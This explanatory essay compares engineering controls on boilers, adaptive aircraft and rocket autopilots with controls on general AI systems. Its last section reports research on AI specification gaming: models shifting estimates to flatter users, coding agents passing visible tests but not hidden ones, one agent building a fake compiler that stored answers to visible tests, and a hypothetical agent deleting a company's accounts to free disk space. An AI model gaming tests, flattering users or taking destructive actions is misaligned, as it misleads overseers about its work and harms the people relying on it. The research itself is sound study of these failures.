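# Which controls over ordinary machines weaken as AI systems become more general

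## What keeps an ordinary machine under control?

To engineers, a machine is under control when its behaviour stays within acceptable limits, as when a lift stops level with the floor or an oven holds its temperature. Over about two hundred years of work on boilers, railways, aircraft, reactors and software, engineers have come to rely on five main ways of keeping machines under control. They write down what the machine must do, limit the conditions it works in, test it, fit devices that stop it when something goes wrong, and study how it fails.

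Most of these methods were developed for machines with one job, but an AI system of the mid-2020s may have thousands. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and customers then use it for tasks that nobody listed beforehand, from drafting contracts to operating a web browser. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety arguments assume precise specifications, hazards that engineers can identify systematically, and components that give the same output for the same input. They think generative AI undermines nearly all of these assumptions, though they grant that older safety arguments already handled probabilistic risk and human operators. The breadth of AI systems may explain the problem, but to judge that, we first need to see how the five controls work on a machine with a narrow purpose.

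### Five controls on a steam boiler

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a burner turns water into steam. The vessel bursts if its walls cannot withstand the steam's pressure. A pressure controller turns the burner up or down to hold the pressure the plant needs. A relief valve (called a "safety valve" in boiler codes) sits on top of the vessel, and a spring holds it shut until the steam pushes hard enough to open it.

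The controller uses feedback. It measures the pressure, compares the reading with a set point, adjusts the burner to reduce the difference, and repeats. Åström and Murray (2006) describe the same loop in the flyball governor of early steam engines, in which two spinning weights closed the throttle as the engine sped up. Nobody has to predict how much steam the factory will use, because the loop corrects the pressure as demand changes. The loop's weak point is delay, because if the burner stays on until the gauge reaches the set point, heat already in the metal carries the pressure past it, and the correction may then overshoot in the other direction. A good thermostat switches the heater off slightly early for this reason. Badly designed feedback can cause oscillation or even runaway behaviour, so the designer needs a model of how the machine responds. Feedback also holds the machine to its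 set point even when that set point is wrong, so the loop needs other controls around it.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), the law on pressure equipment, contains all five in a single annex. A specification states what a machine must and must not do, precisely enough to judge its behaviour. For example, a boiler's specification might include a maximum allowable pressure of 10 bar, and anyone with a working gauge can check whether the boiler stays within that limit.

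The designer then works out the conditions the boiler will face in service: internal and external pressure, temperature, the weight of its contents, wind, earthquakes, corrosive or unstable fluids, and reasonably foreseeable combinations of these. These conditions make up the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system should work. Most are physical quantities with upper and lower limits.

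The manufacturer then tests the vessel by filling it with water and raising the pressure well above anything it should reach in use. The European rule requires a test pressure of at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure (14.3 bar here) or 1.25 times the heaviest service loading, adjusted for temperature, whichever is greater. The American boiler code, in a text that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, requires 1.5 times the maximum working pressure, or 15 bar.

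If the controller fails anyway, the relief valve limits the pressure. The Iowa Legislature's *Safety valves* (2025), a rule for power boilers that went into service before July 1983, requires at least one valve to open at or below the maximum allowable pressure. Together the valves must release all the steam the boiler can generate before the pressure climbs more than 6 percent above that maximum (10.6 bar in this example). Under the rule, a gas-fired firetube boiler, in which hot gas runs through tubes surrounded by water, counts as making at least 8 pounds of steam an hour per square foot of heating surface. One with 400 square feet therefore needs valves that can release 3,200 pounds an hour. This calculation doesn't depend on the controller, and the valve's spring lifts at the same pressure even if the gauge has failed or the burner has jammed.

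An interlock is a device, separate from the controller, that blocks or stops a dangerous action. European law requires safety devices on pressure equipment to be independent of other functions, unless those functions cannot affect the protection. Iowa forbids any other valve between the safety valve and the boiler. Wisconsin's rules for heating boilers require a valve that nobody can reset above the boiler's maximum pressure. All these devices depend on the machine having a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm, such as a boiler that is cold and at atmospheric pressure. Reaching that state still takes some engineering, and the European rules call for a way to remove the heat that remains after shutdown.

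The fifth control is a list of failure modes, the particular ways a part or system fails. Boiler metal, for example, corrodes, creeps (stretches slowly under load when hot), and cracks from fatigue after many cycles of pressure. Each failure mode has a remedy in the design, such as extra wall thickness for corrosion or a stated number of cycles for fatigue.

### How the five depend on one another

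Boilers kept exploding frequently long after engineers had safety valves. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, describes this history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a 1992 paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). High-pressure engines spread after James Watt's patent expired in 1800, and their boilers began to burst. Makers added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

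Leveson gives two reasons why the devices failed. Engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler, so they were partly wrong about the causes they were protecting against. They also assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but real operators had little training and earned more by overriding the safety devices. In the terms used above, the engines had an interlock, but it was based on a poor list of failures and an operating domain that did not match real use.

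The improvement had several sources. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years on experiments into the causes of explosions, and in 1852 Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers, after which steamboat accidents fell. Insurers also collected cases, and Edward Bindon Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) published brief abstracts of the explosions his inspection company had on file, for anyone interested in working boilers safely. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. Those totals are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, and inspection, training and materials were all changing at the same time, so we cannot tell from this history how much of the improvement came from better knowledge alone. We can tell that safety valves were not enough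 to prevent explosions while that knowledge was missing.

The other controls have the same dependence. A vessel can pass a pressure test only because someone decided beforehand what would count as failure. Where a manufacturer proves a design by experiment, the European Union's directive requires the test conditions and acceptance criteria to be set in advance. The result also applies only within the operating domain. A vessel that holds 14.3 bar when new may not hold it after ten years of corrosion, so the designer must allow for corrosion separately. Within those limits, stress in the wall rises smoothly with pressure, so a vessel that holds at 14.3 bar will, other things being equal, hold at every lower pressure. Software is much harder to test because correct behavior on one input doesn't guarantee correct behavior on a similar one.

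Engineers choose interlocks based on the list of known failures. A boiler has a relief valve because engineers knew about overpressure. The specification determines the pressure at which the valve opens, and the most steam the burner can raise determines its size. The valve does little to protect against low water, which leaves bare metal to overheat and weaken, so the boiler may burst at a pressure too low to open the valve. Preventing this requires limits on heat input and water level, which engineers add only if they know about the failure. A weakness in one control, such as an incomplete list of failures, can therefore weaken others while the hardware looks intact.

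Few machines beyond simple logic have ever been tested in every possible condition, although people often contrast AI with older machines as if they had been. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), the US aviation regulator's guidance on custom chips for aircraft, calls a device "simple" only if tests and analyses together can establish that it behaves correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. Every other device is "complex", and an item made entirely of simple parts may itself be complex. For complex devices, the FAA relies on a disciplined process of reviewed requirements, reviewed designs and tests that trace back to the requirements. AI systems should be compared with that standard rather than with exhaustive testing.

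### Why a machine that works can still be unsafe

A boiler's owner buys it to deliver steam at, say, 8 bar. The rule that it must never exceed 10 bar comes from asking what could hurt people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the same distinction for a self-driving car. The system requirement, which expresses what the car is for, is that it take the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A driver braking at that gentle rate from 50 kilometres an hour would need about seven seconds to stop.

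A car can satisfy the first rule by cutting in front of a cyclist, or break it harmlessly by missing the turn and going round the block. Safety requirements come from an analysis of hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to harm. Many hazards arise while the machine is working as its designers intended.

Khlaaf criticizes the habit among AI developers of treating a system that matches human intentions as a safe one, and argues that a risk assessment remains necessary however good the intention behind a system. A full enough statement of what people want from a car would include not endangering cyclists, so in theory matching intentions and being safe might become a single requirement. But somebody would still have to identify the danger to cyclists. The two approaches differ mostly in how engineers arrive at each rule, and a developer who only asks what users want has skipped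 the hazard analysis.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, follows Leveson in holding that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Aviation stays safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. In malicious hands, face recognition does harm because it is accurate. For Dobbe, safety is a property of the machine, people and procedures together, so no one can establish it by examining an AI model alone.

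### Generality, and what else might be to blame

A machine's generality is the breadth of inputs, tasks and actions it can handle without anyone rebuilding it. The boiler controller is narrow in all three. It reads a pressure, holds that pressure steady, and can only turn a burner up or down. A translation program is broad only in its inputs. It accepts almost any text, but it has one task and can only return text. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or a robot body, may be broad in all three.

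Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat breadth as a matter of degree, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection to an earlier scheme that sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general". Breadth is hard to measure by counting uses. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that if a use as loosely defined as "social media" makes a system general-purpose, then an encryption algorithm, which is used in far more places, must be more general still. The paper provisionally counts the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which makes encryption narrow. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes systems that adapt to "known unknowns" within a well-defined task from those that must cope with unknown unknowns across a broad category of tasks. The boiler's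 controller is the first kind, since it adapts to varying demand for steam. For the second kind, nobody can specify the range of situations beforehand.

More general systems also tend to have several other properties, and any of these might be the real cause when control weakens. One is capability, or how well a system does a given task. Capability doesn't require generality, since a chess program can beat every human player and do nothing else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises a well-known definition of artificial general intelligence that also lists broad generality and high performance as separate conditions.

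There is a strong case that complexity makes a machine harder to control, even when its job is narrow. Leveson compares two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. Ontario Hydro's had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, which engineers could check with formal verification as well as ordinary tests. The system under review for Britain's Sizewell B had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and was too complex for the sophisticated verification techniques of the time. The systems differed in more than complexity, since the British one also combined control with shutdown and so its safety device was not independent. Still, neither system was general in any meaningful sense, and engineers could not use formal verification on the more complex one.

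Learning is another candidate. Khlaaf writes that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This applies as much to a model that only looks for tumours in scans as to one that answers any question. Autonomy, the capacity to act without step-by-step direction, is a separate property, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it its own scale. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but does only one job, while a plain chatbot can discuss nearly anything but replies only when a person prompts it.

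Dobbe blames generality and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, but the mechanism he describes depends on complexity. Software has no physical limits to stop designers from adding functions, so they add them until nobody understands the result. Dobbe takes this problem, the "curse of flexibility", from Leveson. If he is right about the mechanism, a general system that stayed simple enough to understand would avoid much of the problem. The ordinary computer is some evidence for this. It is a general-purpose machine, as Leveson observes, and a program turns it into a special-purpose one that engineers can then assess. It is far less clear whether a general-purpose AI model can be narrowed in the same way, because a written instruction does not fix its behaviour as a program fixes a computer's.

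In current AI systems, breadth, capability, complexity, learning and autonomy have mostly increased together, and it is rarely possible to tell from an accident which of them caused it. It is therefore unclear whether generality itself weakens the five controls or is only correlated with whatever does.

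## What does control engineering show about machines that must handle more conditions?

Aircraft designers have often widened the range of conditions a machine must handle without changing its task. Their experience helps separate one part of generality, breadth of inputs, from the wider range of tasks and actions that accompanies it in AI systems. That experience includes a fatal accident and a remedy that NASA has since flown into space.

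### Counting responses against disturbances

The best-known general argument that machines become harder to control as they handle more conditions comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns a regulator that must keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. He summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

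Suppose a regulator has 4 responses to 12 possible disturbances. A table can show the outcome of each combination, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. With only 4 responses, the regulator must use at least one of them for 3 or more disturbances, which then lead to at least 3 different outcomes. Even if it chooses the best response to each disturbance, it therefore cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 3. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

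In a simple example, the wind pushes a platform between 0 and 11 centimetres off its mark, in whole centimetres, and a motor can push it back by 0, 3, 6 or 9. The motor can always bring the platform to within 2 centimetres of its mark, which leaves three possible outcomes (0, 1 and 2), the fewest the law allows. A motor that can push back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 can also limit the outcomes to three, but they are 0, 4 and 8 centimetres. The law limits only the number of outcomes, not whether they are acceptable. Both motors also need a reading of the wind. Without one, a motor can do no better than repeat a single response, and all 12 outcomes remain.

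When an engineer can list the disturbances, responses and outcomes, the law is an easily proved theorem. It becomes an analogy when the regulator is a person supervising a general-purpose machine and the disturbances are whatever the machine might do. Nobody has a list of those disturbances, so their number can't be divided by the number of responses. The condition on columns also fails if the supervisor has a stop button, because stopping the machine turns many different disturbances into one outcome. A boiler's relief valve does the same. A supervisor can also act more than once, and choosing twice from 4 responses gives 16 combinations.

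The analogy still raises a reasonable worry that a person with only a few ways to intervene will leave many kinds of fault uncorrected, if those faults need different corrections. That condition is an assumption of the counting argument, so the argument cannot establish it.

### What a fixed controller can guarantee

A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. Too little gain makes the machine sluggish, while too much causes each correction to overshoot by more than the last because of the delay in the loop. To find safe settings, an engineer writes equations for how the machine responds, combines them with the controller's equations, and calculates whether a disturbance will die away. The standard calculation assumes that the system is linear, meaning that twice the push gives twice the response, and time-invariant, meaning that the same push will give the same response tomorrow.

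No model matches its machine exactly, so engineers leave a stability margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can change before oscillations start to grow, and the phase margin is the extra delay, as a fraction of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate. Rocket designers normally require a gain margin of at least 6 decibels in each direction, according to *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017). Six decibels is a factor of two, so the rocket should stay stable even if it responds twice or half as strongly as the model predicts.

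Errors that fall outside the margins can destroy a rocket. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes a Conestoga rocket that went out of control in 1995 because its designers had the frequency of one bending motion wrong. Nobody had done a full vibration test on the assembled vehicle. In flight, the bending and the steering reinforced each other, and the sustained oscillation used up the rocket's limited hydraulic fluid.

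A factor of two also covers only a modest change in flying conditions. An aircraft's control surfaces deflect air, so their force depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air. In the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, dynamic pressure ranged from almost nothing at the top of a flight to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A gain high enough to steady such a plane in thin air can make it oscillate at lower altitudes.

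Gain scheduling extends a fixed controller over a known range. For an aircraft, engineers pick a set of flight conditions, calculate gains for each, and store them in a table. The controller takes its gains from this table as speed and altitude change. Each entry has its own stability margins, but the table covers only conditions the engineers foresaw, and a plane that is stable at every entry may not be stable when it moves quickly between them. Mathematical guarantees for scheduled controllers therefore tend to require a limit on how fast conditions change. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combined a scheduled controller with an adaptive part in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, and proved that the motion stays bounded if the commands vary slowly enough.

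An adaptive controller finds its own settings during operation. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) quote Drenick and Shahbender's 1957 definition of a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Adaptive control appealed to aircraft designers because fixed gains might limit a fast plane to a small range of speeds and altitudes. But adjusting the gains makes the system time-varying, and VanZwieten and colleagues point out that the usual stability analysis then no longer strictly applies. A loop can be stable at every fixed gain in a range and still become unstable if the gain keeps changing, much as a child on a swing builds up motion by standing and squatting at the right moments.

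### How the X-15 set its own gain

Only one of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive autopilot from Minneapolis-Honeywell. The pilot used the stick to command a rate of pitch or roll. The MH-96 compared the plane's actual rate with that of a simple model, which approached the commanded rate smoothly with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. To make the plane follow the model closely, the autopilot needed the highest gain at which the plane stayed stable.

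It found that gain by raising it until the system began a small oscillation on the verge of instability. It then monitored the size of the oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep it below a preset level. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the test as:

*y* = |filtered control signal| − *k*

The filter passed only the frequencies at which instability was likely, and *k* was the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain decreased when *y* was positive and increased when it was negative.

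Over 65 flights, the MH-96 autopilot kept the plane's response nearly the same in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. It still worked when one side of the tail had half an inch of experimental coating. During re-entry it damped out oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain autopilots in the other two planes, and NASA judged it better for flights out of the atmosphere.

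But the gain often strayed from the critical value. Slack in the mechanical controls delayed its fall during re-entry, and turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's own commands could drive it too low. Too high a gain was more dangerous. A large, slow command could cause this by pushing the electronics to their limit, which hid the small oscillation the autopilot was monitoring. With no oscillation to detect, the MH-96 raised the gain when it should have cut it. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all their movement.

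### The accident of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timed account of a flight by Major Michael Adams. His plane dropped from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet at 10:30:07, with a full schedule of experiments. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for a flight computer and the instruments. Adams switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers told him that he was looking "real good", but their data from the plane had become erratic.

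At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets that turned the plane where the air was too thin for its control surfaces to work. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 first, but evidently forgot. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. After three turns the plane came out of the spin into a steep, upside-down dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The plane broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

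The spin began 36 seconds before the limit cycle, so the limit cycle cannot have caused it. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing triggered the accident, and they criticize managers for not requiring environmental tests of equipment that was not "flight critical". The experiment had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, and NASA reports that its designers did not know the off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage component.

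While the arcing lasted, Adams had no reliable control and very likely could not recognize what was wrong. His attitude indicator did not show which of its two modes was on, and his later corrections matched the mode he had switched away from. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when clear signs of malfunction appeared.

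They blame the controller for the last stage. The MH-96 was known to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and in their view the loads from the oscillating surfaces destroyed the plane. Adams could probably have prevented this by disengaging the autopilot. NASA's 1971 report gives a slightly different mechanism, in which saturation in one axis took away control in another, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they exceeded the plane's structural limits. On either account, the autopilot removed whatever chance Adams had of pulling out of the dive.

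Engineers could have predicted the limit cycle with the mathematics of the 1960s. NASA's later analysis used describing functions, an approximate method for finding when a nonlinear controller will oscillate. Jeb Orr, one of the analysts, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the limit cycle.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. One accident with so many contributing causes is not enough to show how risky adaptation is in general, but it does reveal a specific weakness in the MH-96, the plane's adaptive controller, which estimated its own stability from a single signal that was least reliable when the plane was in trouble.

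### A later design in the same conditions

Dydek and colleagues asked how a modern adaptive controller would have performed. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulation reproduced much of the accident. The plane's heading drifted and stayed around 15 degrees for a while, and the plane ended in a spinning dive with the adaptive gain oscillating.

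The replacement design starts from a scheduled controller with gains worked out at ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive part adds corrections when a control surface loses effectiveness, and a bound in its adjustment rule keeps the adapted settings from growing without limit. Before adapting, the design subtracts the part of the error that comes only from a surface reaching its limit, so it does not respond to saturation by commanding more movement. With the same 80 percent loss, the simulated plane completed the manoeuvre almost as accurately as it did without a fault, although the surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

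The paper claims too much when it concludes that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The 80 percent loss is an assumption, chosen because it was enough to produce similar events, and the new controller was built to handle that kind of loss. The simulation left out the confusing display and corrupted instruments, which were important according to NASA's later analysis. The new design also measures more of the plane's motion than the MH-96 did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bounding the adaptation. We can still conclude that an adaptive controller can withstand a severe loss of control power if its designers have allowed for one.

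### When the model leaves something out

In 1958, engineers at MIT published an early adaptive rule that adjusted a setting in whatever direction reduced the error. The rule could go unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the error. By the early 1980s, theorists had replaced it with rules with proofs of stability. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that those proofs dealt mainly with uncertain parameters, where the designer knows the form of the machine's equation but not the numbers in it. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample in which the form of the equation was also wrong.

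In a slightly simplified version, the designer believes the machine's output *x* follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *v*, where *v* is the push from the controller. The designer wants the machine to respond three times as fast, following d*x*/d*t* = −3*x* + *r*, where *r* is the command. Setting *v* = *r* − *θx* achieves this when the gain *θ* is 2. If the designer's equation is right, raising the gain only makes the machine settle faster, so no gain is too high.

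But the real machine also has a small lag between the controller and the output, such as a motor or valve might add, about fifteen times faster than the machine's main response. With this lag, by the standard calculation, the loop is stable only while *θ* stays below about 34. A fixed controller with a gain of 2 would have been below that limit by a factor of 17.

An adaptive controller can use up that margin by itself. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard rule, in which the gain *θ* grows at a rate proportional to *x* times *e*, where *e* is the gap between the actual and the desired output. When the command is zero and the desired output has settled at zero, *e* equals *x*, so the gain grows at a rate proportional to *x*². Because *x*² is never negative, any disturbance raises the gain and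 nothing lowers it. This would be harmless if the designer's equation were right, but in the real machine a small, persistent disturbance eventually pushes the gain past 34, and the machine begins to oscillate, which raises the gain further.

Theorists answered in two main ways. Some assumed in their proofs that the commands were varied enough to keep revealing the machine's true parameters. Others changed the adaptation rule, for example by capping the gain. Hussain and colleagues use a rule that slows the gain's growth as it nears the cap and stops it there. They prove that the machine's motion then stays bounded for a whole class of omitted dynamics. The main requirement is that the machine would be stable with the gain fixed at the cap.

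The ceiling must therefore be high enough to control the least stable machine the designer allows for, and low enough for the part the model leaves out. In the example above, suppose the designer knows only that the number multiplying *x* in the machine's equation lies between −1 and 1. The paper's conditions then require a ceiling above 4 and, with Rohrs's lag, below about 26. To choose a number in that range, the designer must know at least roughly how fast the omitted lag is. The proof does not hold for arbitrary omissions. Bounded motion is also not necessarily safe, because it can still be large enough to break an aircraft.

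### Limited authority on a moon rocket

Engineers on the Space Launch System, the moon rocket on which NASA launched its first Artemis crew on 1 April 2026, chose to limit the adaptive controller's authority, meaning how much it is allowed to command. A conventional controller with scheduled gains steers the rocket. An additional part, called Adaptive Augmenting Control, multiplies that controller's main steering signal by a factor *k*, which in the early design could not fall below 0.5 or rise above 2. If we leave out those limits and simplify one filter, VanZwieten and colleagues give the rule for *k* as:

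(1/*c*) d*k*/d*t* = *AE* − *BS* − (*k* − 1)

When the rocket departs from its expected response, *E* increases and raises *k*. When the steering commands contain fast oscillations, *S* increases and lowers *k*. The last term always pulls *k* back towards 1, where the conventional controller in effect flies the rocket alone. The constants *A*, *B* and *c* set the strength and speed of the adjustment.

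The adaptive controllers of the early 1960s, including the X-15's MH-96, inspired the oscillation term, but the rocket's engineers used it differently. The MH-96 constantly adjusted its gain toward the highest workable level. The rocket's engineers followed the principle "do no harm", so the adaptive part should do very little unless something has gone wrong, and it should never raise the gain far enough to cause a limit cycle. They also kept the option of turning the adaptive part off, which leaves a simpler controller to fall back on.

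The limits of 0.5 and 2 correspond to the 6-decibel margins that the conventional controller must already have, so the rocket should be stable at any constant *k* in that range. But *k* changes during flight, so this is only a rough guide, and NASA spent two years on further analysis. A mathematical proof covers the terms that raise *k* and return it to 1, but the engineers had to change the design to satisfy the theorem. The proof technique does not work for the oscillation term, which they analysed with describing functions. They also simulated extreme cases meant to break the controller, and VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that there could be unidentified failure scenarios.

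NASA flew a prototype of the software in 2013, before this analysis began. It programmed an F/A-18 fighter to respond like the much heavier rocket and flew it on 95 rocket-like trajectories. On the rocket's first launch, on 16 November 2022, *k* generally stayed within 10 percent of 1, except in yaw as the boosters burned out, when the engineers expected uneven thrust to change it. The launch is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal flight, but it hardly tests whether that part can save a rocket in trouble. Evidence that it can comes from the F/A-18, where it calmed a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable, and from simulations, where it added about 5 decibels of gain margin on average.

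Limiting authority removes some possible responses, so the controller can handle fewer conditions, as Ashby's law would lead us to expect. A rocket that needed three times the usual gain would get only twice. But the limit lets engineers work out the worst that the adaptive part could do. This suggests that a machine can handle a wider range of conditions without losing its guarantees if its designers limit how far it can change itself and know enough about the machine to choose the limits.

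However, each of these machines did only one task, and its controller depended on that. The MH-96 and the rocket's adaptive part both measure error by comparing the vehicle with a model, written beforehand, of how it should respond. The conditions that varied were also physical quantities engineers can measure, such as speed and air density. An AI agent that drafts contracts and operates a web browser has no single correct response to compare itself with. It is also unclear what quantity its designers could hold between 0.5 and 2 to keep its behaviour within acceptable limits.

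## Can the desired behaviour still be written down?

Tests take their pass marks from the specification, and interlocks take their limits from it, so if nobody can write down what a general-purpose model should do, those controls weaken too.

### When a specification is complete

A specification is complete if it determines whether each action the machine might take is acceptable. Engineers can write a nearly complete specification for a boiler, because only a few quantities matter and each limit is a number that anyone can check.

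A request to draft a sales contract is different, because many different contracts would be good and a bad one can fail in ways that nobody listed. Developers therefore rely on partial measures such as tests, scores and people's ratings, and on documents in ordinary language that the model must interpret.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to explain the tradeoff between following orders literally and interpreting them. A system that follows orders literally can do something unsafe, because orders leave so much out. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete the company's accounts. A system with more freedom to infer what people meant can avoid such mistakes, but its developers are less able to predict what it will do.

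Partial measures cause a different problem when developers train a model on them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the developers intended that behaviour. Scoring well on the measure without doing what the developers intended is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

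Ratings are an early example. If the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones, training teaches the model to agree with its users. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine AI systems for the probability of uncertain events, with and without a hint of what the user believed or stood to gain. The score is how far the estimate moved, as a share of the distance it could have moved in that direction. For example, if a model's estimate is 40 percent without the hint and 46 percent for a user who thinks the event likely, it has moved 6 of a possible 60 points and scores 10 percent. The nine systems scored between 9 and 35 percent.

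### What the tests leave out

Gaming is easiest to measure in software, where AI agents now write more code than anyone can read and developers judge it largely by tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' reference version, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine those features in the ways the specification requires. The reference program passes both sets, so the tests are not impossible. The study's measure is:

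gap = percentage of visible tests passed − percentage of hidden tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. Suppose one table lists employees by department number, and another gives each department's name. To list the names of departments with more than ten employees, the database must join the two tables (JOIN), group the rows by department name (GROUP BY), and keep only the groups with more than ten rows (HAVING). The visible tests check these operations separately. In one program that Zhao and colleagues inspected, the agent had written separate code for each operation. The grouping code could not find columns that came from a join, so a query like this one failed. The program passed all of the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

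Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, even on large tasks, but the gaps grew with task size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The kernel is 73 times as long as the JSON parser, so on this trend its 90th-percentile gap would be about 50 points larger. Length is only a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into modules.

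Zhao and colleagues think that larger programs have larger gaps because combinations multiply faster than features. Ten features can form 45 pairs, while 40 can form 780. But the number of visible tests in the benchmark hardly grew with program length. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 on average, or one for every 96 lines of the reference program. Tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, or one for roughly every 840 lines. The growing gap may therefore have as much to do with sparser testing as with longer programs.

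More capable models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Weaker models did almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. The researchers attribute this to stronger models being better at working out the design that the tests and the specification imply.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

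Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably unfinished work. In their clearest case of gaming, an agent was asked to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agent produced a fake compiler that stored the right outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the agent's attempts compared only their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the fake compiler.

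Deliberate exploits like this were rare. The SQL program was more typical, and Zhao and colleagues say its agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. They also ran their tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. Nobody had tuned it to *SpecBench*, yet it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from its failure to reject invalid programs, which were missing from the tests used during its development. A gap can therefore appear even when the developer never aimed at the visible tests. It can also be zero for a program that does not work, because such a program fails both sets of tests.

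If agents were exploiting what the visible tests left out, adding the missing kind of test should reduce the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried this by letting agents see tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. These results, and the larger gaps of weaker models, suggest that the agents often could not do the harder work.

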